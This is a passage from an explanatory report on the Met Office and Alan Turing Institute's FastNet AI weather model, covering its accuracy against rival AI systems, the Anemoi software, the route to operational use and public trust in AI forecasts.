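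The Met Office's *AI to take weather forecasting by storm* (2023) named exceptional rainfall and thunderstorms among the events the partners hoped to forecast better. Jean Innes, then the Turing's chief executive, called fast and accurate forecasts of damaging weather "the big hold-out problem in weather prediction". FastNet has not solved this problem, since even the experimental UK configuration predicts too little heavy rain.

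The partners also wanted forecasts that need less computing. Dale describes AI models as tens of thousands of times faster than physics-based ones, which would let forecasters run larger ensembles and start them closer to when people need them. At an event reported in the Met Office's *AI crucial to tackling environmental challenges*, its chief scientist, Stephen Belcher, said that physics-based models were unlikely to provide global climate information at kilometre scale for another 10 to 20 years, and asked whether AI could do it more cheaply. That is a longer-term interest, which FastNet does not address because it forecasts ten days ahead.

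According to the Met Office, its experts taught the Turing's researchers meteorology and how to evaluate a weather model, while the Turing contributed experience in designing AI models and training them on cloud computers.

### Funding and the changes at the Turing

The Turing and the Met Office paid for version 1.0 themselves, according to Daub and colleagues, who don't give an amount. Computing was probably a small part of the cost, since eight graphics processors trained the O96 model in under a week. Staff probably cost much more, because the version 1.0 report has 33 authors.

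The Turing has changed a great deal since 2023. In October 2025 it announced a set of national missions. One was to build "sovereign capability for environmental forecasting", according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025). In April 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public research funder, published a review of the institute. Charlotte Deane, who oversees AI at UKRI, said the review recognised the Turing's value but made clear that "significant change is needed". According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the aim is to serve the country's needs in national resilience, security and defence.

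Weather forecasting remains part of these plans. In May, the Alan Turing Institute advertised a fixed-term post for a principal research scientist to lead work on AI for weather forecasting within the environmental forecasting mission (*Theme Lead*, 2026). In late November, Times Higher Education reported that a new review had found the institute on the right trajectory after a turbulent period (*Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*, 2026). Neither partner appears to have published anything on how the changes affected FastNet's budget or staff.

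### The main AI systems in 2026

The table compares FastNet with five systems that ECMWF, Google and the German weather service (Deutscher Wetterdienst, or DWD) run every day.

| System | Grid spacing | Single forecast or ensemble | Starts from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single v2 (ECMWF) | About 31 km | Single | ECMWF analysis | Operational since February 2025; v2 since May 2026 |
| AIFS ENS v2 (ECMWF) | About 31 km | 51 members | ECMWF analysis, altered slightly for 50 members | Operational since July 2025; v2 since May 2026 |
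| AICON (DWD) | 13 km | Single | DWD analysis | Operational since March 2026 |
| WeatherNext 3 (Google) | About 11 km at the surface, 28 km for most upper-air variables | 64 members | ECMWF analysis and recent satellite images | Operational in 2026 |
| AI-DOP (ECMWF) | About 100 km and 30 km, in two versions | No ensemble described | Observations only | Real-time prototype, November 2026 |
| FastNet 1.1 | About 104 km | Single | Met Office analysis | Daily research trial |
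| FastNet UK configuration | 31 km, and 1.5 km over the UK | Single | ERA5 and UKV analyses | Research experiment, October 2026 |

ECMWF's AIFS has gone furthest in replacing the whole range of a conventional model's products. Its ensemble runs four times a day and forecasts 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS 2.0*. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) lists ocean waves and extra land-surface variables among the additions of May 2026. The single-forecast version already predicted rain, cloud cover and solar radiation. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes a final network layer that cannot output negative rainfall, an error that developers had previously corrected after the forecast. Changes of this kind improved rainfall scores by up to 12 per cent.

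AICON (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to FastNet because a national weather service, Germany's DWD, built it around its own physics-based model, ICON. DWD also trained it on its own reanalysis instead of ERA5. That reanalysis has a 13 km grid, compared with 31 km for ERA5, and a new map every three hours, whereas FastNet uses six-hour intervals. The shorter step should help to preserve detail, because fewer small features become unpredictable in three hours than in six. DWD's forecasters now use AICON as one of their sources for weather warnings.

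Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 3 makes a new forecast every hour. The latest ECMWF analysis is always 6 to 12 hours old when forecasters can use it, whereas the satellite images are only about an hour old. *WeatherNext 3*, Google DeepMind's page about the model, reports that hourly updates gain two to three hours of lead time for rain, which matters most for fast-developing storms. The model has also learned from thousands of weather stations and can estimate the temperature at any location. The page mentions the model's use in Search, Maps and Gemini, so people in the UK can get AI forecasts from Google whatever the Met Office decides about FastNet.

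AI-DOP, which needs no analysis, takes the last 30 hours of observations in five six-hour blocks, builds its own internal representation of the atmosphere and forecasts from that. According to ECMWF, it can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations arriving, and could in principle update it every half hour. It still uses only some of the available observations. If this approach eventually matches AIFS, starting from the Met Office's analysis will be a weaker reason to have a separate model.

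### Where their accuracy can be compared

No published test compares FastNet with any of these 2026 systems on the same forecasts. Dale told AI Magazine that FastNet's progress showed how agile the public sector had been. The article places FastNet "firmly in the leading pack" on internal benchmarks, which the Met Office has not published with the article. In the published 2022 scores, FastNet was behind GraphCast, which Google has since replaced with better models.

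Google compared WeatherNext 3 with AIFS ENS v2 on live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026. For upper-air variables, WeatherNext 3's error, measured by the continuous ranked probability score, was about 10 per cent lower over the first week of each forecast. Six weeks is a short test, and Google scored each model against a slightly different version of ECMWF's analysis. WeatherNext 3 also did better at weather stations that were not in its training data, which is more independent evidence.

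DWD compared AICON with ICON over a full year, using the same grid spacing and starting analysis for both, and scored them against weather stations and balloons. AICON was better for most surface variables in the first few days, especially in summer. It was worse for surface pressure after about two days and for geopotential in winter, a weakness similar to FastNet's.

This test is also a reason to be cautious about FastNet's lead over the Global Model in 2022, because the published comparison uses only analyses. When Göcke and colleagues scored AICON against DWD's own analysis instead of observations, its advantage over ICON was much larger. They attribute part of the difference to converting model levels to observation heights, which adds more error for AICON because it has fewer levels.

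A coarser version of AICON, trained on rollouts of up to 24 hours, had a lower RMSE than ICON for most upper-air variables in the Northern Hemisphere and the tropics in June 2025. But the rollouts weakened features smaller than about 1,000 km, so DWD trained the operational version on single steps only, accepting a higher RMSE. FastNet's developers kept the rollouts and changed the loss function instead. Comparing the two models by RMSE alone would therefore favour FastNet because DWD deliberately chose not to train on rollouts.

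### What Anemoi is and what stays specific to FastNet

The developers wrote the software for version 1 themselves. Version 2 is based on Anemoi, which dates from 2024 and is a set of tools for making weather models. ECMWF's *Anemoi* (2026) divides the tools into three parts.

The first part of Anemoi prepares data. Weather archives usually store maps in formats that suit meteorologists, but training software needs to read thousands of maps quickly and in random order. Anemoi converts reanalyses, observations and national archives into a suitable layout. The second part trains the network and records each run so that others can reproduce it. The third part runs the trained model to make forecasts.

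Developers describe the network, data and training schedule in configuration files, so they can change the mesh or add a dataset without rewriting the rest. They can also add components for others to use. DWD, for example, added tools to Anemoi for building networks on ICON's triangular grid. The European Meteorological Society lists the Dutch, Finnish, Swiss, Belgian, French, German and Norwegian services among the contributors.

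In their model card, the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute announce the move without explaining it. ECMWF argues in general that no weather service should have to rebuild the whole set of software itself. FastNet's developers also wanted global and UK forecasts from one model, and the Norwegian weather service had already built this kind of model with ECMWF.

DWD uses Anemoi for only part of AICON. DWD rewrote the software that runs the model each day, leaving out unneeded features, to make it reliable enough for operations.

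After the move, FastNet's network will have less to distinguish it. The UK configuration and AICON both use graph transformers on a mesh made by subdividing an icosahedron. Three other things remain specific to FastNet:

- The UK configuration learns from the UKV's analyses.
- Its developers designed the wavelet loss, and the combination of loss functions in version 1.1, to keep forecasts realistic. Other services can copy these methods, because the developers have published them.
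- FastNet has to start from Met Office analyses and fit into the Met Office's forecasting system. The Met Office is working on this integration now.

The global version of FastNet is less of a national model than AICON, because its training data came from ECMWF, not the Met Office.

### The case for a national model

One argument for building FastNet is that it gives the UK what the Turing calls "sovereign capability". Forecasts protect lives, power supplies and transport, so the UK should not depend on a supplier that could withdraw a model or change its terms. Access can also end for ordinary reasons. When ECMWF upgraded its systems in May 2026, it stopped its daily runs of outside AI models, including Aurora and FourCastNet, and anyone who relied on those runs had to find another source.

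A national service can also decide which weather matters most. FastNet's developers gave the UK extra weight, which a company training a global model has little reason to do.

An AI weather model also has to stay matched to its starting data. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model in May, its analyses changed too. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that AIFS made clearly better forecasts from the new analyses after further training on data from the upgraded system. The Met Office also upgrades its models, and an AI model that starts from its analyses will need similar retraining. A team that built the model can retrain it on the Met Office's timetable.

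Dale's main concern is trust. She told Tech Monitor that using an AI model without complete confidence in it would undermine the public trust the Met Office has built up over 150 years. People who trained a model are better placed to explain its faults. FastNet's developers could suppress the honeycomb pattern because they could retrain the model, which a user with access only to the forecasts could not have done.

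These arguments support having the skills, data and computing to train a model in the UK. They are weaker arguments for an entirely separate design. FastNet was never independent in that sense, since its training data and mesh design came from elsewhere.

### The case for adopting or adapting an existing model

AIFS is available now, and the UK helps pay for it as a member state of ECMWF. ECMWF publishes the forecasts as open data and lets anyone download the trained single and ensemble models. The Met Office could therefore run AIFS on its own computers, which would address much of the concern about a supplier withdrawing access. It would also gain forecasts of rain and cloud and a 51-member ensemble, none of which version 1 of FastNet provides.

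A national team also has to keep up with larger ones. WeatherNext 3's upper-air forecasts are about as accurate as its predecessor's were at lead times six hours shorter, a gain Google made in little more than a year. Physics-based forecasting has historically gained about a day of lead time per decade, or 2.4 hours a year. Scientists working on a global model to match AIFS are also unavailable for problems that ECMWF and Google will not solve for the UK, such as forecasting heavy showers over Devon.

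Several people at ECMWF have argued for sharing software, though they were discussing weather services in general and not arguing against FastNet. Florence Rabier, speaking at the same event as Belcher, pointed out that weather services everywhere can use the open-source code that technology companies release. In ECMWF's *Anemoi*, Florian Pappenberger expects the shared software to "democratise access" to AI forecasting and speed up its development. Matthew Chantry, who leads ECMWF's machine-learning strategy, argues in ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution* that the shared software lets member states build and improve models in a consistent way.

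Adapting an existing model takes much less computing than training a new one. Moldovan and colleagues trained AIFS with 260,000 updates on ERA5, then about 7,900 on ECMWF's operational analyses. The second stage had 3 per cent as many updates, but each covered between one and twelve forecast steps, so the stage probably took about a fifth as much computing as the first. The Met Office could try the same with its own analyses, starting from the public version of AIFS. It could also add the UKV data and FastNet's loss functions.

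The AIFS results suggest that training data may matter more than network design. Version 1.1.0 was 4 to 6 per cent more accurate than the previous version, and a controlled comparison showed that additional training data accounted for most of the improvement in the upper air. If so, the Met Office's most valuable contribution is its archive of UK weather, which it could use with any suitable network.

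The disadvantage of adapting AIFS is that the British version would be a poor check on the original if AI models trained on the same data fail on the same extreme events, as Zhang and colleagues suspect. FastNet's global model may have the same problem. Training FastNet on a long Met Office reanalysis, as DWD did with its own, would probably make it more independent of AIFS than using a different network would.

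Besides developing FastNet, the Met Office is taking part in WeatherGenerator, which it describes as an attempt to build a general AI model of the Earth system for many different tasks. With FastNet 2 on Anemoi, it could also run an experiment to help show whether it needs its own model. It could train FastNet and an adapted AIFS on the same UKV data, start both from the same analyses and score them against the same British weather stations and radar. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. If the adapted AIFS did as well as FastNet, a separate global FastNet would be hard to justify, but the Met Office would still need its UK data and a team able to train models on them.

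## When could FastNet contribute to official forecasts and warnings?

The Met Office has not given a date. In November 2026 it was still evaluating FastNet and working out how to fit the model into its forecasting system. Version 2, which is still in development, will probably be the first to enter service, because the developers plan no more updates to the public version 1.1. Meteorologists could then start consulting FastNet's forecasts alongside others fairly quickly. Using it for the public forecast or for warnings would take longer, because it would have to forecast rain, give results more often than every six hours and do well in live tests.

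### What the Met Office has said

The Met Office says in its November description that the partners are developing both global and UK forecasts. It is also working towards integrating FastNet into its operational workflows, the systems and people that turn observations into forecasts. Its staff are assessing AI forecasts of current and past weather to find out where they would be most useful. The goal is "not to completely replace" physics-based models, so FastNet could take over part of their work. For example, it could supply extra ensemble members while the Global Model continued to produce the analyses.

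Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer, said in its July news release that the Met Office will change its operational system only when the evidence is clear and the new model has performed well across a range of uses. The Met Office does not appear to have published numerical thresholds for this, such as a score FastNet has to reach or how many months it has to run without a fault.

Germany's experience gives a rough idea of how long the last stage can take. According to Göcke and colleagues, the German weather service, DWD, began technical operation of AICON in September 2025 and put it into full operational use on 2 March 2026. In between, DWD's forecasting department checked the model as part of its daily routine. If FastNet followed a similar schedule, it would enter service about six months after the Met Office began running a finished version on its operational system. The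 Met Office has not announced when it will start those runs either.

Dale told Tech Monitor that the shift to AI "hasn't fully happened yet". She cited Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate the effects of a new technology in the short term and underestimate them in the long term.

### The daily trial

The Met Office runs the trial in near real time, starting FastNet from the Global Model's analysis. It publishes a world map of FastNet's forecast of temperature at 2 m and wind at 10 m, alongside matching maps of the Global Model's 72-hour forecast and of its analysis. Readers can compare where the two models forecast a mass of cold air or a band of strong wind, but a few global maps are not enough to judge which model is generally more accurate.

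According to a disclaimer, the trial is research and its maps should not be used commercially or as an aid to decisions. The maps may also be unavailable at times, whereas an operational forecast has to arrive on time every day because airlines, energy companies and the public rely on it.

The Met Office could get some of the answers it needs without a live trial. It could start FastNet from its own archived analyses of 2022 instead of from ERA5. This would remove the advantage FastNet gets from ERA5's use of later observations and show how much of FastNet's lead remained.

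In a live trial, nobody knows the outcome beforehand, so the developers cannot choose settings that happen to suit the test period. Google trained the production model of WeatherNext 3 on data up to 30 June 2026 and began its live test on 1 July, according to *WeatherNext 3*.

Running FastNet live also shows whether the whole forecasting chain works, including when an analysis arrives late or is incomplete. It gives meteorologists experience of using FastNet before they know what the weather will do, which matters because a forecast that looks helpful in hindsight may have been one of several that disagreed at the time.

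The trial also compares FastNet with the upgraded Global Model instead of the 2022 version. In the Met Office's *Climate newsletter* (2026), its director of science, Simon Vosper, called the upgrade the biggest positive step in the Met Office's forecasting systems for many years. The Met Office says the upgraded system shows rain and snow more realistically and gives better guidance on cloud and fog. These are the physics-based system's most visible improvements, and version 1 of FastNet forecasts none of these conditions.

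The main weakness of a live trial is that evidence builds up slowly. At two forecasts a day, a six-week test like Google's gives 84 comparisons at each lead time, whereas the published test covering 2022 had 730. The number of independent cases is smaller still, because forecasts made 12 hours apart describe much the same weather. Google also could not use one of its rainfall datasets because the final version for that period was not yet available.

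FastNet's forecasts of severe weather take even longer to assess. A British winter rarely brings more than a dozen named storms, and few of them are severe enough for a red warning, so the Met Office needs to test FastNet on past storms as well as in the live trial.

### The public release

Outsiders can run version 1.1. The Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute released its weights, the numbers set during training, under the Open Government Licence v3.0, which lets anyone copy, adapt and use them, even commercially, if they credit the source. A tag at the top of the model card instead lists the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which has similar terms. The scripts that run the model are under the stricter GNU Affero General Public License v3.0, which requires anyone who offers a modified version as an online service to share the modified code with its users.

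The release supports inference but not further training, so another weather service would struggle to adapt the model to its own analyses. The model card suggests using it for benchmarking, studying notable events and running sensitivity experiments. In a sensitivity experiment, a researcher might lower the pressure at the centre of an Atlantic storm by 2 hPa and see how the forecast for Ireland changes.

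The developers exclude operational forecasting, safety-critical decisions and public warnings from FastNet's intended uses. They judge the model unfit for these uses, but the Open Government Licence does not forbid them. A company could probably build a forecasting service on the weights, but it would be acting against the developers' advice and would have no warranty if the forecasts were wrong.

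### Reliable starting data

FastNet cannot begin a forecast until an analysis is ready. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) points out that most AI models share the delays of the physics-based system and are limited by its quality. The paper proposes a regional AI system that needs no conventional analysis.

According to Thomas's figures for June 2025, the Met Office waited 2 hours and 20 minutes for observations and took 58 minutes to run a seven-day forecast. Even if FastNet ran instantly, it would shorten the total time by less than a third. Its speed would be more useful for running many forecasts at once.

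FastNet would also make a poor backup. If a fault stopped the Global Model, FastNet would soon have no new analysis to start from, unless the Met Office had prepared it to use one from another centre, such as ECMWF.

For each run, software has to convert the Met Office's analysis to FastNet's coarser grid and smaller set of levels. Mistakes in this conversion can be hard to notice, because a neural network still produces a forecast when its input values are in the wrong order or units. DWD makes such mistakes less likely by building AICON's live input from the same ordered list of variables used in training.

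The Met Office would also have to monitor the forecasts themselves. Suppose FastNet's typical error in UK temperature rises from 1.5 to 1.8 °C in the month after an upgrade to the Global Model. If the Global Model's error has risen by as much, the weather was probably harder to predict. If only FastNet has got worse, the new analyses may be too different for it to handle, and the developers may need to retrain it.

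Some checks do not need observations. For example, FastNet's training does not enforce conservation of mass, so a drift in the global average of surface pressure would be an early, easily calculated sign that something had gone wrong.

### Rain, gusts and the hottest hour

The Met Office issues warnings for rain, thunderstorms, lightning, wind, snow, ice, fog and extreme heat. Version 1.1 is closest to being useful for wind and heat warnings, because it forecasts the wind at 10 m and the temperature at 2 m. But it does not forecast gusts, which do much of the damage in a storm.

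FastNet's six-hour step can miss the hottest part of the day. Suppose the temperature on a summer day rises and falls in a smooth wave, from 16 °C at 3 am to 34 °C at 3 pm Universal Time. A perfect forecast for noon and 6 pm would give 31.4 °C at both times. Relying on those two values would underestimate the day's maximum by 2.6 °C, which could decide whether the Met Office issues a warning.

The experimental UK configuration from Chappell and colleagues does forecast rain, but with the same six-hour step. A forecast of 30 mm in six hours could mean steady rain that drains away or a cloudburst that floods a town in 40 minutes. The rainfall rate it forecasts for the end of each period doesn't show whether there was a cloudburst two hours earlier.

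The developers could train a new network with a shorter step, using hourly data from ERA5 and the Met Office's UK analyses. With three-hour steps like AICON's, a ten-day FastNet forecast would take 80 steps instead of 40, so errors could build up over more steps. Alternatively, the developers could keep the six-hour step and train a second network to fill in the hours between.

Forecasters deciding whether to issue a warning also need to know how likely a dangerous outcome is, so a FastNet ensemble may matter as much for warnings as the extra outputs do.

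### Services that depend on the forecast

Many users receive forecasts for a runway, a railway line or a wind farm rather than a weather map, and their own software often uses those forecasts to make decisions. A new model can disrupt these systems even if it is more accurate overall.

An energy company might use the Met Office's wind forecasts to predict how much electricity its turbines will generate. In moderate winds, a turbine's output rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed. If FastNet forecast winds 5 per cent weaker than the Global Model did, the company would predict about 14 per cent less electricity. It could adjust its formula if it had notice and a set of past FastNet forecasts.

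In a blog post about AI and supercomputing, the Met Office says it is cautious about new methods that change the results, because the changes can have disproportionate effects when businesses and critical operations rely on those results. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) describes the revolution more broadly, as a change in how organisations develop and verify forecasts, turn them into services and maintain trust, rather than as a single technical breakthrough.

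The Met Office has started asking what different users need. In its *How will AI weather forecasts make maximum impacts for users?*, Steve Ramsdale, a senior operational meteorologist, wants staff who work with aviation, energy and transport to help design the products, though he says it would be simple to "just throw AI-driven data out there" and see how people use it.

The Met Office also has an established method for introducing changes, called a parallel suite. Staff run the new system alongside the existing one and compare the two before switching. For FastNet, a parallel suite would have to include the products as well as the maps, so that the energy company could find the 14 per cent before it cost the company money.

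### The role of forecasters

FastNet would join the models that forecasters already compare. The Met Office's *What do meteorologists do?* explains that meteorologists look at forecasts from several centres, including ECMWF and the German and US weather services. They are more confident when the models agree, and less confident when the models disagree or when one model's forecast changes sharply from run to run.

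This would be the easiest way for FastNet to start contributing, because a forecaster can ignore its output when it looks wrong. FastNet would not need to forecast everything, since a meteorologist could use its storm tracks and take the rain forecast from the UKV.

However, forecasters would have to treat agreement between FastNet and the Global Model as weaker evidence than agreement between two models that start from different analyses. FastNet and the Global Model start from the same analysis, so if that analysis misses a developing low west of Ireland, both forecasts may miss the storm.

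Ramsdale expects meteorologists to keep checking model output for biases and correcting it where necessary, and the Met Office is training its staff in data science and AI for this purpose. His *Towards a Future Forecast Process* describes research that applies machine learning to an archive of severe weather warnings and coarse weather data. The aim is to draw forecasters' attention to particular hazards, so that they spend less time preparing routine products. Because forecasts are imperfect, he considers human intervention and intuition "vital to effective decision making". His more recent *Beyond the forecast* (2026) returns to the relationship between human expertise and AI, and its subtitle includes the phrase "why human expertise still matters".

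AI may also write some of the forecast text. *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data* describes a project with Amazon Web Services to produce text such as the Shipping Forecast from weather data. This project is separate from FastNet, which produces numerical forecasts. The Met Office gives a similar reason for both: forecasters would have more time for cases that need judgement. It compares the change with the arrival of computers in the 1960s, which altered forecasters' work without replacing them.

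Dale's main reason for keeping physics and people involved is rare events. She told AI Magazine that major heatwaves and extreme floods are "exactly what we need to predict". She is also concerned about what AI might displace. In the Met Office's *The AI dilemma* (2026), she recalls being struck by someone's description of AI as "soul-sucking", and asks what might be lost in exchange for its benefits.

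### Will the public trust it?

A warning is useful only if people act on it. After the red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, the Met Office surveyed people in the affected area and found that 96 per cent had known about the warning and 97 per cent of those had taken action.

Met Office researchers surveyed more than 6,000 UK adults to find out how AI might affect this trust. They asked how confident people would be using physics-based and AI forecasts for everyday and high-stakes decisions, and how accurate people thought each kind was. The journal *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems* published the study in 2026. Most of the figures below come from the Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* and *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*.

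| Response | Physics-based forecasts | AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Confident using them for decisions | About 80% | About 40% |
| Very confident | 30% | 11% |
| Consider them accurate | About 78% | About 45% |
| Don't know how accurate they are | Under 1% | About 20% |

The "very confident" figures come from TechRadar's article *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*, not from the Met Office's summaries. TechRadar also reports higher overall confidence than the Met Office does, at 87.7 per cent for physics-based forecasts and 49.4 per cent for AI. The two may be reporting answers to different questions.

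Part of the gap reflects uncertainty rather than distrust. Excluding "don't know" answers, about 56 per cent of people thought AI forecasts would be accurate, compared with 79 per cent for physics-based ones, which reduces the gap from 33 percentage points to about 23. Edward Pope, who led the study, calls the public's attitude a "rational scepticism", because people have decades of experience with physics-based forecasts and almost none, as far as they know, with AI ones.

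The survey may not predict how people will react to FastNet. Its questions were about forecasts made by AI, whereas the Met Office expects to combine AI with physics-based models and keep meteorologists in charge of the result. People may also care more about who presents a forecast than about which model produced it. In BBC News' *Could AI cost me my job as a weather forecaster?*, the Met Office meteorologist Aidan McGivern stresses the importance of trusted presenters.

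The survey also doesn't show that fewer people would act on a heat warning if FastNet had contributed to it. Researchers could test this by giving similar groups the same warning with different descriptions of how the Met Office made it, then asking each group what they would do.

Pope's team plans to repeat the survey to see whether attitudes change. He says the Met Office must show the value of new methods openly and "in ways that matter to people". It could start by publishing the daily trial's scores next to the maps, including how often each model correctly forecast the temperature and wind in towns people know.
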